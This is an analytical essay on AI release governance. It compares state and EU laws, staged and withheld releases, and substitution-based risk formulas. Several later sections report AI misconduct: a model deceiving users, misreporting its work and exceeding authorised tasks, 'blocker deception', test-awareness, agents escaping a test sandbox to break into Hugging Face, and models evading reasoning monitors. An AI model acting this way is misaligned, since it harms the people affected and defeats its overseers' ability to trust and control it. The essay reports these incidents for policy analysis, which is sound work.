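In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, such as the ingredients of a food. For many other compelled statements, courts apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The state must have a compelling reason for the rule and show that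 no narrower rule would work.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a reporting law can fail. California required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny because a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a contested political question. It found that the state could have served its interest in transparency with a narrower rule.

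The previous month, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a California rule that was closer to requiring a comparison of release options. The rule made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, and plan to reduce the risk. The state could obtain these assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court still applied strict scrutiny, so a state could not avoid a speech challenge simply by keeping a developer's comparison secret.

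A developer could argue that a required comparison forces it to give opinions about what is best for society. The state could answer that the chance of a model helping someone build a weapon is a matter of product safety, closer to a drug's side effects than to the meaning of hate speech. That answer is stronger for estimates of physical harm than for a judgment about which release plan is best.

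The trade-secret objection rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. A government that forces a company to publish them may therefore have to compensate the company. A comparison of release options could reveal launch dates, sales forecasts and model abilities that rivals don't know about.

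The redaction clause in SB 53 already deals with this problem. In AGORA's text of the law, developers must keep the unredacted versions for five years. New York copied the clause. The original RAISE Act also gave state officials access to a developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions. A comparison could have followed the same rules.

At least one developer has raised both objections against a related law. In December 2025, xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. The lawsuit came too late to influence SB 53. It could have influenced New York's amendments three months later, but legislators kept the duty to publish risk summaries, which is open to the same objections. No court is known to have ruled on whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act violates the First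 Amendment.

The speech rulings may have made California's drafters cautious, since both came more than a year before SB 53 became law, but this is only an inference. The rulings don't apply in the EU, where companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office and have no First Amendment claim to resist doing so.

### Pressure from Washington

State legislators also had to consider whether Congress would override their laws. In May 2025, the House voted to suspend most state AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, less than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws came about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

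Both laws contain some evidence that legislators were thinking about federal rules. If the federal government adopts a standard for reporting safety incidents that is at least as strict as their own, the states can let developers follow it instead. But neither law offers this option for its other requirements.

The timing also counts against this explanation. SB 1047 didn't require a comparison of release options in 2024, and neither did the RAISE bill when Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, two months before the House vote. The threat from Washington can't have removed a duty that was never in the bills, but it may have encouraged New York to adopt California's wording in 2026, because matching state laws are harder to attack as a patchwork.

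### How far each explanation reaches

| Explanation | What is documented | What is inferred | Where it could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government approval | Developers can release models without a regulator's consent | Drafters saw no place for a comparison | All three |
| Company policies | Both state legislatures cite them, and the Code uses similar thresholds | Drafters did not look beyond them | All three |
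| Dropped duties | A veto in California and deletions in New York and the EU | A stricter rule might have led to comparisons | All three, but the dropped duties differed |
| Delay and competitiveness | Officials and experts worried about burdens on developers | The worry extended to comparing options | All three |
| Speech and trade secrets | Two court rulings in 2024 and the redaction clauses | Drafters avoided a comparison because of them | California and New York |
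| Federal preemption | The vote in the House and the executive order | New York matched California partly for protection | Mainly New York |

The influence of company policies best explains the missing comparison in all three places. This explanation has the most direct evidence, and it accounts for both the form of the rules and what they leave out. Fear of delay probably helped keep the rules in that form. Nobody could copy NEPA directly because there was no government approval, but several existing laws show that drafters could have adapted it.

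The three omissions are also less independent than they look. New York's legislators inherited the gap when they adopted California's wording. California and the EU drew on some of the same people. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and Anka Reuel, who helped write it, were both vice-chairs for the Code. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who led work on the Code's safety rules, reviewed the report's draft. A small group of experts who thought about AI safety in terms of thresholds could easily have left out a comparison of release options twice, though nothing suggests that they discussed one and decided against it.

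## Delayed, restricted and withheld release as real options

OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed, narrowed and cancelled releases, so developers can do more than release a model to everyone or scrap it. Without those other options, a duty to compare release options would make little sense. No law made the two companies consider alternatives first. They usually explained why the option they chose was safe enough, but rarely showed the public how it compared with the options they turned down.

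### Levels of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, classified AI systems from 2018 to 2022 by how much of each system outsiders could reach. Her six levels run from fully closed to fully open:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the system exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Gain access in steps over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
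| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to a model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run a copy of the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also get the training data and all other components | BigScience's BLOOM |

At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, Solaiman also distinguishes between opening the model to anyone and "gating" it, which means admitting only people the developer has selected. Gating works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then cut off a user who misbehaves. Approved users can still share a password or a screen, or pass on a copy of a model they have downloaded, but Solaiman considers gating useful because it makes sharing harder.

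The gradient describes how users reach a model but omits other things a developer can vary. GPT-2 appears as "staged", though the public could download each size that OpenAI released. Two products at the same access level can also differ greatly in what they will do, if one refuses to help with hacking and the other doesn't. To describe a release option fully, a developer has to state the date, users, permitted uses and working capabilities as well as the level of access.

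### Telling the options apart

A **delayed release** is a general release of the same model at a later date. If the developer runs new tests in the meantime, it may learn something that changes its decision. A delay without new tests helps only if other people use the time, for example if browser makers fix flaws that the model is good at finding. They can fix these flaws much faster if they have access to the model. If the developer retrains the model during the delay, the result is a different model, and the developer has to assess its risks again.

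A **restricted release** can be narrow in three ways. Suppose a model is good at finding security flaws:

- The developer can restrict it by user and admit only verified security teams.
- It can restrict it by use, so that anyone may check their own software but nobody may attack other people's.
- It can restrict it by capability and train the model to refuse to write attack code for anyone.

Restricting use is hard to enforce because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions. Restricting capability avoids that problem but takes a useful tool away from defenders, so developers often lift the restriction for users they trust.

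A **staged release** starts as a restricted release and widens as evidence comes in. Solaiman's definition requires only that the stages occur over a predetermined period, but a timetable adds little safety unless bad results at one stage can stop the next. She notes that serious research into a system's effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so a developer that opens its model to selected companies one week and to everyone the next will mostly catch obvious faults.

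A **withheld release** keeps the model from everyone outside the company. Staff may still use it every day to write code, run experiments or train its successor. Withholding a model is therefore very different from switching it off, although both leave the public without access.

A developer can't reverse the release of **open weights**. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safety filters. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in 2025 to run more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A company can start with hosted access and open the weights later, but it can't do the opposite. If an AI law required a list of irreversible commitments,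 as NEPA does, open weights would belong at the top.

Poor security can make a cautious release irreversible. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs, in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, among other things, and at first published only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, or weights, and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million on 20 August (OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up*, 2019). It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November (Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

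Between stages, OpenAI worked with outside partners who studied how people might misuse the model and how it might benefit society. It also published a technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models with researchers. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Under this stated plan, GPT-2 was a staged release in the strict sense.

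By November, other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". That was a reasonable aim for an experiment in publishing, but it means the decision to release the full model depended partly on the value of finishing the experiment, not only on how dangerous the model was.

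OpenAI's posts explained the staging but did not estimate what researchers lost over the nine months, or how much more misuse a full release in February might have caused. So GPT-2 shows that a company can stage a release and stick to the plan, but not whether staging prevented any harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the caution was reasonable, because OpenAI did not yet know what it had built.

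### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It was the first system card Anthropic had published without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software.

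Anthropic said in the card that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led the company not to make it generally available. A limited set of partners would instead use the model to defend their systems. Anthropic restricted the release by user and by use rather than withholding the model.

Mowshowitz describes Mythos Preview as the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially kept from the public entirely. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately, and Solaiman lists Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher as models that stayed closed after their developers announced them. Mowshowitz is more convincing on the difference in evidence, since Anthropic had a specific worry about Mythos Preview and OpenAI had only a general one about GPT-2. By his account, if Anthropic had released the model, anyone with a credit card could have used it to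 attack essentially all the world's software.

Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, had not required the restriction. Anthropic could apparently have released the model generally under the policy, but it chose a narrower release. This resembles the earlier biology model example, in which both release plans passed the test but one was much safer. Anthropic's decision shows that a company can look beyond an acceptability test, even for a model that it could have sold widely.

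In the card's opening summary, Anthropic gave the size of the jump in capabilities as its reason. The summary names two options, general availability and the partner programme. It doesn't compare either with the third option of selling a public version with the hacking skills blocked, which Anthropic did two months later.

Any comparison should also include a drawback of the partner programme. Solaiman warns that gating gives developers more power, because they decide who benefits from a model. Apple was one of the partners, according to MacRumors (2026), but a small software company outside the programme could not use the model to find flaws in its own software, although attackers might later use a similar model against it.

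### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Claude Fable 5, which had extra layers of safeguards, went on general sale. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not design Mythos 5 to be "safe for general use", and that the company warned that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect.

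Under this arrangement, the public got most of the model's abilities, and a few trusted organisations got the rest. It shows that developers don't have to choose between keeping a strong model to a few partners, as Anthropic had in April, and giving everyone the same version.

Anthropic presented the choice mainly as a question of safeguards, but an analysis of alternatives would also have compared the public launch with keeping the April arrangement for longer. Waiting would have delayed ordinary customers' access to a better model for coding and research, but it would also have given Anthropic more time to find weaknesses in the safeguards, such as the one that led US officials to suspend access to Fable 5 that month.

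The suspension shows how a restriction by capability can fail. A user who bypasses Fable 5's safeguards gets something much closer to Mythos 5. Limiting release to selected partners is safer in this respect, because an outsider would first have to steal an account or persuade a partner to help.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used a delay, new tests, a restriction and a short staged launch for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, which was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its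 hacking ability.

Anthropic, by contrast, insisted that month that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies may have faced different risks or judged similar risks differently. Neither published a comparison, so outsiders had no good way to tell which.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Under its rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations through its Daybreak Access programme, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI restricted the model's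 most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published before the launch, contains unusually detailed evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. On a newer set of 20 serious flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had known about.
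- It refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59 percent.
- OpenAI gave both models tasks that were extremely hard or impossible, and planted a tempting way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

These figures compare two models, but not two ways of releasing Astra. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is a judgement about whether the risk was acceptable. Astra still complied with 8.5 percent of the forbidden requests in those trials, though other safeguards might have caught these. OpenAI didn't estimate whether another month of work would have lowered that figure, or how much risk would have remained if it had restricted the whole model to selected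 organisations until October.

OpenAI did warn of one drawback of the option it chose, which was that safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. A comparison would have needed this kind of information for each option. OpenAI also acknowledged delaying parts of the release but didn't give the original date, so readers can't work out how long customers waited.

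The delay was only partly voluntary. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and SB 53 probably barred the company from ignoring that rule. But the rule required only adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could choose among the release plans that provided them.

In late October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model went to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to software developers, at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. These may well be adequate, but a lower price brings more users and so more chances for misuse, which a test of the model's capabilities would not measure.

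### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the new version had deceived users more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

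The new version was also better in one way, because it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. For example, an agent told to book a flight should try a second airline if the first website fails, but it should not use a colleague's credit card without permission.

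Jain weighed a benefit of the new version against a harm, which is the closest OpenAI came to a public comparison. But Jain described only how the model behaved and didn't discuss ways to release it. OpenAI could have offered GPT-6.1 Astra only as a chatbot without outside tools, where exceeding its authority would do less damage, or limited it to a few companies that agreed to supervise it closely. OpenAI may have considered both options, but the press accounts don't mention them. They also give no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short.

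OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It kept refining the underlying model and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Customers who had expected an upgrade in October waited a few weeks longer, so the choice was less disruptive than "scrapping" a model might suggest.

Misleading reports were one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its replacement did not clearly solve the problem. According to the safety overview in OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

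GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much more honest than the version OpenAI shelved, but in the overview OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. To understand why the shelved version failed and GPT-6.2 Astra passed, readers would need scores for both. Mowshowitz adds that similar scores may be misleading because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

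OpenAI also restricted access to the riskiest functions. At launch, only a small, separately approved group in a programme called Daybreak Red was to get a version that refuses fewer hacking requests. A company can therefore judge a model safe enough for general sale but still restrict an ability it considers too risky.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. MacRumors reports that the agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They escaped the test environment while trying to complete their assignment, took over outside accounts and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated the incident, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

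No customer had asked for the attack, and withholding the model had not protected Hugging Face. Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar. These cases show that a model can pose risks without being released, which is easy to overlook when the main worry is that criminals will misuse it.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model that is good at hacking could cause serious harm. A malicious person may use it, or the model may take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Withholding a release prevents most malicious use, though someone could still steal the weights. It does much less to prevent unauthorised actions, because the model can take them whenever staff give it tools and internet access.

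OpenAI also said its later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than the same models would have been behind the public safeguards. A developer that delays a release for three months while its staff use the model with weaker controls may reduce the risk from public use but increase the risk from internal use.

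OpenAI responded by changing how it trained and used its models internally. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring. It delayed a larger training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. By mid-November, it had resumed training with the models cut off from the internet.

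OpenAI also began monitoring the written reasoning of Astra-class models, both in the public product and inside the company. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that these models could evade such monitoring when testers instructed them to try, so monitoring lowers the risk of internal use but may not eliminate it.

Developers tell the public much less about internal use than about release. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on internal deployment takes up less than one page out of more than 70. California collects summaries of internal risk but doesn't require them to compare ways of using the model.

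Internal use can also begin well before the public hears of a model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company published the system card, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Claude Mythos Preview*. A comparison made just before launch would have come too late to cover those weeks.

A developer that lists "withhold the model" as an option has to say whether its own staff would use the model freely, use it only on computers without internet access, or stop using it altogether. The break-in at Hugging Face could have happened under a policy of free internal use even if OpenAI had never released another model.

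## The no-release baseline when rivals may release

A developer deciding whether to withhold a model has to predict what its rivals will do. If a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous model, the developer may lose customers by withholding its own without protecting anyone. The no-release baseline therefore has to include the models that rivals would release if this developer held back. Substitution is the extent to which those models would cause the same effects as the withheld one. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk that would exist without it.

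Federal agencies have similarly defended coal and oil projects by arguing that someone else would supply the fuel anyway. Two appeals courts examined that claim closely, and their rulings suggest what a developer would have to prove.

### The argument in five premises

A developer who concludes that withholding achieves nothing is relying on all of these premises:

1. At least one rival has, or will soon have, a model that can do the same harm.
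2. The rival will release it whatever this developer does.
3. The rival will release it so soon that the wait makes no difference.
4. People who would have misused this developer's model will do just as much damage with the rival's.
5. Once one such model is available, another adds no further harm.

If these assumptions all hold, the same harm occurs with or without the release, so a developer that withholds its model gives up revenue and useful applications without preventing any harm. A developer with good safeguards can also claim that its release reduces harm by drawing users away from a product with worse safeguards.

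But each premise can be partly true. A rival may be likely but not certain to release a similar model, and it may take four months to do so. Some attackers will switch to the rival's model, and others will find it too weak or too closely monitored. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, other organisations released larger models within nine months, so there was some substitution, but nobody could use those models until they were released. In most cases the argument shows only that withholding achieves less than it seems to.

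### Coal leases in Wyoming

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal land, planned to lease four tracts in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The tracts held about two billion tons of coal, and leasing them would extend the life of two mines that produced nearly a fifth of the country's supply. Power plants burning this coal would emit about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6 percent of US emissions in 2008. In its environmental impact statement, BLM concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce national emissions, because other mines would supply the coal instead.

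Judge Briscoe called this a "perfect substitution assumption" in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) and rejected it for two reasons. BLM had no evidence for the assumption, because the agency had not compared coal prices or checked how quickly other mines could increase production. The assumption also contradicted basic economics. BLM itself had written that the replacement coal would cost more than coal from the basin, and at a higher price power companies would burn less coal and more of other fuels.

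A government forecast that BLM had used elsewhere in its analysis also suggested that the country would burn less coal if it cost more. In a scenario where coal cost 52 percent more than expected in 2030, the country burned 16 percent less of it. Most coal use continued despite the large price rise, which gives BLM's argument some support. Substitution could therefore have been substantial, but BLM had assumed it would be complete.

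The court did not require BLM to use any particular economic model. It also left the leases in place while BLM corrected its analysis, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts. Judge Baldock wrote separately to avoid endorsing the court's comments on climate science, but he agreed that BLM had got the economics wrong.

The same reasoning applies to AI, although AI has no single market price as coal does. An attacker who can't use the best model may need more time, skill or money to get the same result from the next best one, and some attackers will give up.

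### Oil in the Beaufort Sea

Hilcorp, an energy company, wanted to build a gravel island off Alaska and extract about 120 million barrels of oil over 15 to 20 years. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) estimated that the project, called Liberty, would lead to 64.57 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 89.94 million tons without it. BOEM explained that the replacement oil would come from places with weaker environmental rules and need more transport.

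Environmental groups objected that BOEM had used a market model for the no-action alternative but had only added up emissions for the drilling options. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, Judge Paez (2020) rejected this objection because only the difference between the options mattered. If BOEM had subtracted the replacement oil's emissions from the project's and compared the result with zero, the gap would still have been 25.37 million tons.

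The groups succeeded with their other objection, that BOEM's model held foreign oil consumption constant. New oil adds to world supply and lowers the price, so people abroad buy more. The model counted the oil that Liberty would displace but left out this extra consumption.

BOEM replied that one project was too small to affect the world market noticeably and that the agency lacked reliable data on foreign consumption. The court found no evidence for the first claim and pointed to published studies that had made similar estimates. It held that BOEM must either estimate the effect or explain thoroughly why it could not. The court set aside the project's approval, partly because of separate errors about polar bears.

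An AI developer makes a claim like BOEM's when it argues that its safer model will displace a rival's dangerous one. The developer would have to show that people would switch from the rival's model, because a new model may also attract people who would otherwise have used neither.

### What *Seven County* changed

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County* requires judges to defer to agencies and lets agencies leave out the effects of separate projects. It weakens both rulings, the oil ruling more than the coal ruling.

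Paez had relied heavily on a 2017 case, also called *Sierra Club v. FERC*, in which a court made a regulator estimate the emissions from burning a pipeline's gas. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the Supreme Court effectively overruled that approach. An agency may now be able to leave foreign emissions out of its study. In an earlier 2025 ruling, described by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, an appeals court agreed with the Energy Department that foreign emissions were too speculative to need detailed analysis.

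But BOEM counted the indirect emissions that made drilling look better and omitted the ones that made it look worse, and a court could still find that unreasonable. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court did not overrule the precedents requiring agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental effects.

The coal ruling is sturdier because it turned on a lack of evidence, and agencies must still explain their decisions reasonably. *Sierra Club v. FERC* (Walker, 2025) shows how much explanation may now be enough. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had approved a 32-mile gas pipeline to a power plant in Tennessee. For its no-action alternative, FERC assumed that someone would build another pipeline if it refused this one. All three judges accepted the assumption, and the court said it had to be "at its most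 deferential" towards such predictions.

FERC had better grounds for its prediction than BLM. The Tennessee Valley Authority had already decided to replace a coal unit with a gas turbine and had promised to buy all the pipeline's capacity for 20 years. An AI developer would have similar grounds for predicting a rival's release if the rival had announced a launch date and signed up customers. A general belief that "someone will build it" is closer to what BLM offered.

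Walker also distinguished the baseline from causation. The pipeline that the company builds can still be a cause of a result even if another pipeline would have brought about the same result. By the same logic, a developer whose model helps an attacker has contributed to the attack even if a rival's model would have helped just as much. The rival's model should be considered when comparing release options, but it does not determine who is responsible.

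Agencies now usually win. Danko and colleagues count 13 relevant appeals court decisions in 2025 after *Seven County*, and agencies won nearly all of them. But they can still lose. ELR's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026) reports that a district judge ruled against BLM over an oil project in Wyoming. One of her findings concerned how BLM had eliminated slower drilling and lower emissions as alternatives.

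A challenger who proves an error may also win a weaker remedy than before. In the coal case, BLM argued that it would have issued the leases whatever the emissions were, but raised the point too late. That argument would be stronger today, because courts need not overturn an approval unless the agency might have decided differently.

### A formula for the harm that a release adds

The five premises can be turned into numbers. Suppose that criminals could use a model to carry out serious cyberattacks that would not otherwise happen:

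- *h* is the expected number of attacks per month if the developer releases the model.
- *T* is the number of months that the analysis covers.
- *s* is the probability that a rival releases a comparable model if this developer does not.
- *L* is the lag, the number of months before the rival does so.
- *h′* is the expected number of attacks per month with the rival's model.

If the developer releases its model, the expected harm is *hT*. If it does not, there is a probability *s* that criminals will have the rival's model for the remaining *T − L* months. As long as a second model adds nothing to the first, the harm attributable to the release is the difference:

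*hT − s·h′·(T − L)*

If *h* and *h′* are 0.02, *T* is 12, *s* is 0.8 and *L* is 4, the gross harm from the release is 0.02 × 12, or 0.24 expected attacks. Without the release, the rival's model would cause 0.8 × 0.02 × (12 − 4), or 0.128. The release therefore adds 0.112 expected attacks, a little under half of the gross figure.

In reality, a second model will often add some harm, because its safeguards may have different gaps or it may reach people who can't get the other one. If *a* is the share of the rival model's harm that adds to the total when both models are available, the formula becomes *hT − (1 − a)·s·h′·(T − L)*. With *a* = 0.5, the result rises to 0.176.

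| Assumption | Attacks attributable to the release |
|---|---|
| No rival will release a comparable model | 0.24 |
| A rival probably will, and a second model adds half its harm | 0.176 |
| A rival probably will, and a second model adds nothing | 0.112 |
| A rival certainly will after four months, and a second model adds nothing | 0.08 |
| Perfect substitution: an equivalent rival model certainly arrives at once, and a second model adds nothing | 0 |

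The answer is zero only if all the premises hold completely. If a rival is certain to follow with an equally harmful model, the developer still adds the harm done during the lag, which is *h* × *L*. This amount is 0.08 whatever period the analysis covers, but it is a third of the gross harm over one year and a thirtieth over ten. A developer could therefore make its contribution look tiny by choosing a long period and reporting a percentage. A rule that allowed this calculation would need to fix the period in advance.

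The original formula can mislead when the rival's model is more dangerous. If *h′* is 0.04 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives −0.016, so releasing the model appears to prevent harm. This would be right only if the release kept attackers away from the rival's model. If the rival launches anyway and attackers switch to its more harmful model, the release still adds 0.112 attacks, which come entirely from the period before the switch and the chance that the rival never launches. BOEM's result in the oil case had a similar flaw, because it assumed that new supply would only replace other supply.

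Developers have to treat benefits the same way. If a rival would soon offer hospitals an equally good model, a developer that holds back its own would delay the benefit to patients by only a few months. A developer that subtracts its rivals' harm from its own but claims the full benefits of its release is measuring harms and benefits against different baselines.

All of these inputs are uncertain, and a developer that wants to launch has a reason to choose a high *s*. In the first example, raising *s* by ten percentage points lowers the attributable harm by 0.016. The formula can't correct a biased guess, but outsiders can challenge a stated probability more easily than a general claim that rivals will catch up.

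### How far behind the rivals are

The lag of open-weight models is especially important because their release can't be reversed. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The second figure is relevant because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

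If *s* stays at 0.8 and a second model adds nothing, a three-month lag gives 0.096 attributable attacks and a seven-month lag gives 0.16. On either estimate, withholding the model would prevent a substantial part of the harm, but far from all of it.

Both estimates concern general ability. An open model could match the leading model from a few months earlier in mathematics and coding but be much worse at finding unknown software flaws, or the other way round. A developer would need to estimate the lag for the specific ability it is worried about. It would also need to consider other leading companies that keep their weights private, since one of them may be only weeks behind. That company's safeguards would affect how much harm its model did.

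The estimates also come from a period when leading developers usually released their best models. Competitors could study these models and sometimes train their own on the models' answers. If a leader had kept its model private, its followers would have had less to copy and might have taken longer to catch up. The observed lag may therefore be shorter than the lag in a no-release baseline.

### Releases that hasten rivals

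A release can change what rivals do. It proves that an ability is achievable and pressures competitors to launch sooner. If the developer publishes the weights, rivals can also build on the model directly. When a release changes what rivals do, premise 2, that the rival will release its model whatever this developer does, fails. *s* and *L* then each need two values, one with the release and one without it.

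Suppose that without the release, a rival has an 80 percent chance of launching after four months, as before, but with the release, the rival is certain to launch after two. If the rival's model adds half the harm it would cause alone, the total with the release is 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 10, or 0.34 attacks. The total without it is still 0.128, so the release adds 0.212 attacks instead of 0.176. If the rival's model added all of its harm, the release would add 0.312 attacks. That is more than the 0.24 from the developer's own model, so the developer would understate the risk even if it ignored substitution.

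Competitors may learn what is possible even if a developer holds its model back, as they did when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in a system card without putting it on general sale. A rival might also hurry to serve the customers a cautious developer leaves waiting, which would shorten the time before a comparable model is released in the no-release baseline.

### Baselines that move with the market

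Several laws and company policies already compare a model with a baseline. Whether that baseline includes rivals' models matters most when risk grows in small steps. Suppose each new model is 10 percent riskier than the most dangerous one on the market. Every developer could call its own addition minor, but after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times the original.

Environmental lawyers call a version of this problem cumulative effects. Kranz and Perls explain that federal regulations required agencies to consider these effects from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024. An agency had to add a project's impacts to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. Courts also stopped agencies from dividing one project into small pieces to make its effects look minor. Since *Seven County* and the withdrawal of the common regulations, it is unclear how much of the duty to study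 cumulative effects remains.

### The state laws

California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York copied, excludes information from a model if people can already get it in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, and they include frontier models. So if ten rival models explain how to grow a dangerous virus and no book or website does, the developer of an eleventh model that also explains it still has to count that risk.

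Under this baseline, developers compare every model with sources outside AI, so small increases from one model to the next mostly still count. But people can post a model's answers on a website, and a later developer might argue that the website is now a public source. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not apply to an AI agent that carries out an attack itself.

Small harms can also fall outside both laws because the laws count only single large incidents. A series of attacks that each killed ten people would not meet the definition, even if together they killed thousands.

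### The EU Code

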